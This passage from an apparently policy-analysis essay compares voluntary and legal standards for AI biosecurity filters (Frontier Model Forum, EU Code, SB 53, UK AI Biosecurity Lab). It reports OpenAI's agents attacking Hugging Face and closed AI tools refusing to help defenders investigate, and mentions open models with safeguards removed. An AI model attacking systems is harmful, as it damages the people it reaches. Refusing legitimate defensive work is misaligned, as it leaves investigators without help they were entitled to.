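Sharing a filter cuts the risk from members by about four-fifths, but cuts the total risk by only about a sixth if the outsider's model is just as useful. If someone has removed the safeguards from an equally capable open-weight model, every entry in the last column becomes 100%.

The condition about usefulness matters, though. If only the members' newest models can troubleshoot a difficult virology experiment, the outsider's weak filter makes no difference to someone who needs that help, and the members' column is the right one to read. On the estimates above, that would last between three months and a year. A members' standard can therefore lower the risk from each new ability for a while, but after that it mostly moves the risk to outsiders' models.

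A government could use a delay of this kind, perhaps a year, to tighten DNA screening or prepare a treatment, but only if the company that first noticed the ability warned officials. Someone who did need a member company's model would also leave traces that the company could investigate.

Stricter members also drive away people who mean no harm. After OpenAI's agents attacked Hugging Face in July, closed AI tools refused to help with the investigation because they couldn't tell defenders from attackers, according to an Nvidia statement quoted by The National. Hugging Face used GLM 5.2, an open-weight model, to analyse more than 17,000 of the agents' actions. Nvidia has an interest in this account because it sells chips to those who run open models. The account is still a fair warning, because closed models that share a filter could all refuse an urgent and alarming question from a vaccine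 laboratory. The laboratory might then turn to an open model, which might have no CBRN filter.

The obvious remedy is to include outsiders, but every arrangement leaves out somebody important. The Frontier Model Forum has announced a pilot with non-members but not named any. The White House accord includes SpaceX and Nvidia but not Microsoft or Amazon. In November 2026, ten companies including OpenAI, Anthropic, Mistral and Cohere backed the Paris call for AI safety and security, which commits them to some independent testing and common technical standards. BetaKit's *Government of Canada signs international declaration on AI safety and security* notes that Google, Meta, and the US and Chinese governments had not signed, and that it was unclear how anyone would enforce the commitments.

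### What Europe and California require

Laws can apply to companies that would never join a voluntary industry group. The two most relevant are the EU's AI Act and California's Transparency in Frontier Artificial Intelligence Act (SB 53, 2025). The General-Purpose AI Code of Practice (2025) sets out a way to comply with the EU law.

| | Frontier Model Forum | EU Code of Practice | California's SB 53 |
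|---|---|---|---|
| Who has to follow it | Six members, voluntarily | Developers that sign the Code. The AI Act's underlying duties also bind those that don't. | Developers of models trained with more than 10²⁶ operations. The main duties fall on those with over $500 million in annual revenue. |
| CBRN danger | A model gives novices significant extra help with a biological weapon. | A model significantly lowers the barriers to a CBRN attack or increases its possible impact. | A model gives expert-level help with a CBRN weapon and materially contributes to more than 50 deaths or serious injuries, or over $1 billion in damage, in one incident. |
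| Main duties | Members publish their own risk guidelines and may share information. | Developers assess the risk, decide in advance what level is acceptable, add safeguards and report to the EU's AI Office. | Large developers publish a safety framework and follow it. Developers report critical safety incidents to the state, normally within 15 days. |
| Penalty | None that the forum has made public | Under the AI Act, up to 3% of worldwide turnover or €15 million, whichever is higher | Up to $1 million per violation |

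Neither law sets a detection rate or requires a particular filter. The Code lists filtering training data, prompts and answers as possible safeguards, and the developer must show that its choice is adequate. SB 53 leaves still more to the company. A developer might comply by following a weak published biology plan, but could face a penalty for falling short of an ambitious one.

The laws therefore don't make the forum's work redundant. A regulator deciding whether a filter is adequate needs a test, and so far the companies and their contractors have written most of these tests. SB 53 also requires large developers to explain how they incorporate industry-consensus best practices into their frameworks. If the forum published a recommended test for biology filters, a Californian official could ask a company outside the forum why it hadn't used it. A voluntary document among six companies could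 thus gain some legal weight without legislators voting on it.

SB 53 avoids one problem with the forum's jailbreak scale by not letting a company excuse a dangerous answer on the grounds that a rival's chatbot gives the same one. The law disregards information that is publicly available in substantially similar form, but only if it is available from a source other than a foundation model, the large general-purpose kind of model that the law covers. The forum could copy this rule.

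Membership of the forum doesn't reliably show which companies accept outside rules. Meta, a member, declined to sign the EU Code in 2025, while xAI, which is not a member, signed its chapter on safety and security.

Other governments may go further. In November 2026 the Australian government said it would legislate for independent evaluation, rapid incident reports and "significant penalties", enforced by a new regulator. It has published no draft law or threshold, and Piper Alderman's *Mandatory AI Safety And Security Protections For Frontier AI* (2026) points out that the announcement doesn't address limits on how officials may use what companies report. That would worry the forum, which argues that companies share less when what they disclose can be used against them. In the US, the proposed Frontier Act would let the government suspend a model that posed an imminent catastrophic risk,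 according to Transformer.

### The UK's AI Biosecurity Lab

In October 2026 the UK government announced the AI Biosecurity Lab, an independent non-profit. According to the government's announcement, reprinted in The St Kitts Nevis Observer's *Great Britain*, the lab will receive £100 million of public money. OpenAI will add £100 million in computing and model credits, and access to its most capable relevant models. Anthropic will contribute up to £100 million in credits, access and technical support. Google DeepMind will collaborate on research.

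Hindustan Times describes preventing AI from helping anyone build a biological weapon as one of the lab's two objectives. According to the government's own text, the lab will start more narrowly, with earlier detection of biological threats and faster development of vaccines and treatments. Neither involves writing rules for chatbots or testing their filters, so the lab is better understood as a way to use the time gained when filters delay misuse.

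The companies' contributions could make up two-thirds of the headline total, but they are not equivalent to cash. A laboratory can't pay a virologist in model credits, and the credits probably cost the companies less than their stated value. They also encourage the lab to build its tools on its donors' models, which matters little while it is working on vaccines but would matter a great deal if ministers later asked it to judge whether those donors' biology filters were good enough.

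Britain's AI Security Institute already does such work. According to the law firm Burges Salmon, it and its US counterpart, the Center for AI Standards and Innovation, have tested safeguards at OpenAI and Anthropic, which gave them non-public tools and details of how the safeguards work. In the October announcement, the institute received a further £120 million, which *UK vows 100 mn euros for biosecurity lab* (Reid, 2026) mistakenly reports in euros. A government institute with this access to two competitors can compare their filters without either company seeing the other's. But the companies take part voluntarily and could presumably stop.

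### Who should write the standard

The best argument for letting companies write the standard is that they know most about the problem. They see which questions people ask, how jailbreaks change from month to month and which harmless subjects set off their classifiers. They can also move faster than governments. Anthropic and its partners had a draft jailbreak scale within weeks of the Fable dispute, while the US government's revised DNA screening policy arrived 15 months late.

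Google, OpenAI and Anthropic are planning a standards body partly because of government delay. The companies first wanted federal oversight, but a draft executive order failed to win enough support within the administration, according to *Google, OpenAI, Anthropic plan a Standards Authority for Frontier AI* (Stan, 2026). 李 adds that Mark Zuckerberg of Meta and Jensen Huang of Nvidia had publicly opposed the idea, and that the White House then told the three companies to agree on standards among themselves first.

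The companies based their plan on FINRA, the self-regulatory body for US brokers. FINRA answers to the Securities and Exchange Commission, a government agency, and brokers that deal with the public generally have to join. But the AI body would have no government oversight, and its powers are still undefined. It would also decide which models are advanced enough to need assessment, and the FTC's chairman worries about that kind of influence over competitors.

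A standard that several companies must accept may also end up at a level that all of them can easily meet. Whether this does harm depends on how good their filters already are. If five filters missed 2% of dangerous questions and a sixth missed 50%, a dangerous question put to all six would have about a 55% chance of getting past at least one. A common minimum that left all six missing 5% would lower that chance to 26%. But if all six already missed only 2%, the chance would be 11%, and companies that relaxed to the permitted 5% would raise it to 26%. A minimum is therefore safest when companies have to publish how far they exceed it, because they then still have a reason to do better than it requires.

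Panjabi (2026), in *I served as the White House's top biosecurity official*, objects that the White House accord leaves companies largely responsible for deciding what safeguards should look like and when a risk is serious enough to act on. The deadlines that followed don't change this much, because each company could meet them with a different definition of dangerous biology. According to CNA's *US administration officials met with signers of AI accord on Thursday* (2026), the signatories are to form an internal team and hire an external auditor by December 31, 2026, and have minimum internal standards by the end of January.

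Panjabi would rather agree in advance on a specific observation and the action it would trigger, as his team did for bird flu. One of his triggers is evidence that someone without advanced training used AI to solve experimental problems that previously required an expert's judgement. He pairs it with independent testing of models before release. This kind of standard is more useful than another attempt to define "significant" uplift, although people would still argue about whether a particular case met it.

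Some in the industry support outside checks. Elon Musk has suggested that competing companies test one another's models before release, according to Fladgate's *AI Round-Up* (2026). Rivals would certainly be motivated to find flaws, perhaps too motivated, and they would learn a good deal about unreleased products. Mathur reports that Amodei now wants mandatory testing by government agencies or licensed third parties, with regulators able to block a release. A company that already spends heavily on safety would find such rules easier to meet than many of its competitors would, but the proposal would at least take the final decision on release away from the companies.

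A sensible arrangement would have companies propose the definitions and supply recent jailbreaks, and a public institute choose the final questions, keep some secret and run the same test on every model. The institute could download open-weight models and test them without asking permission. It could test closed models through an ordinary account, and ask for deeper access where the law or the company allowed it. It could then publish each model's detection and false-positive rates without revealing any of the questions.
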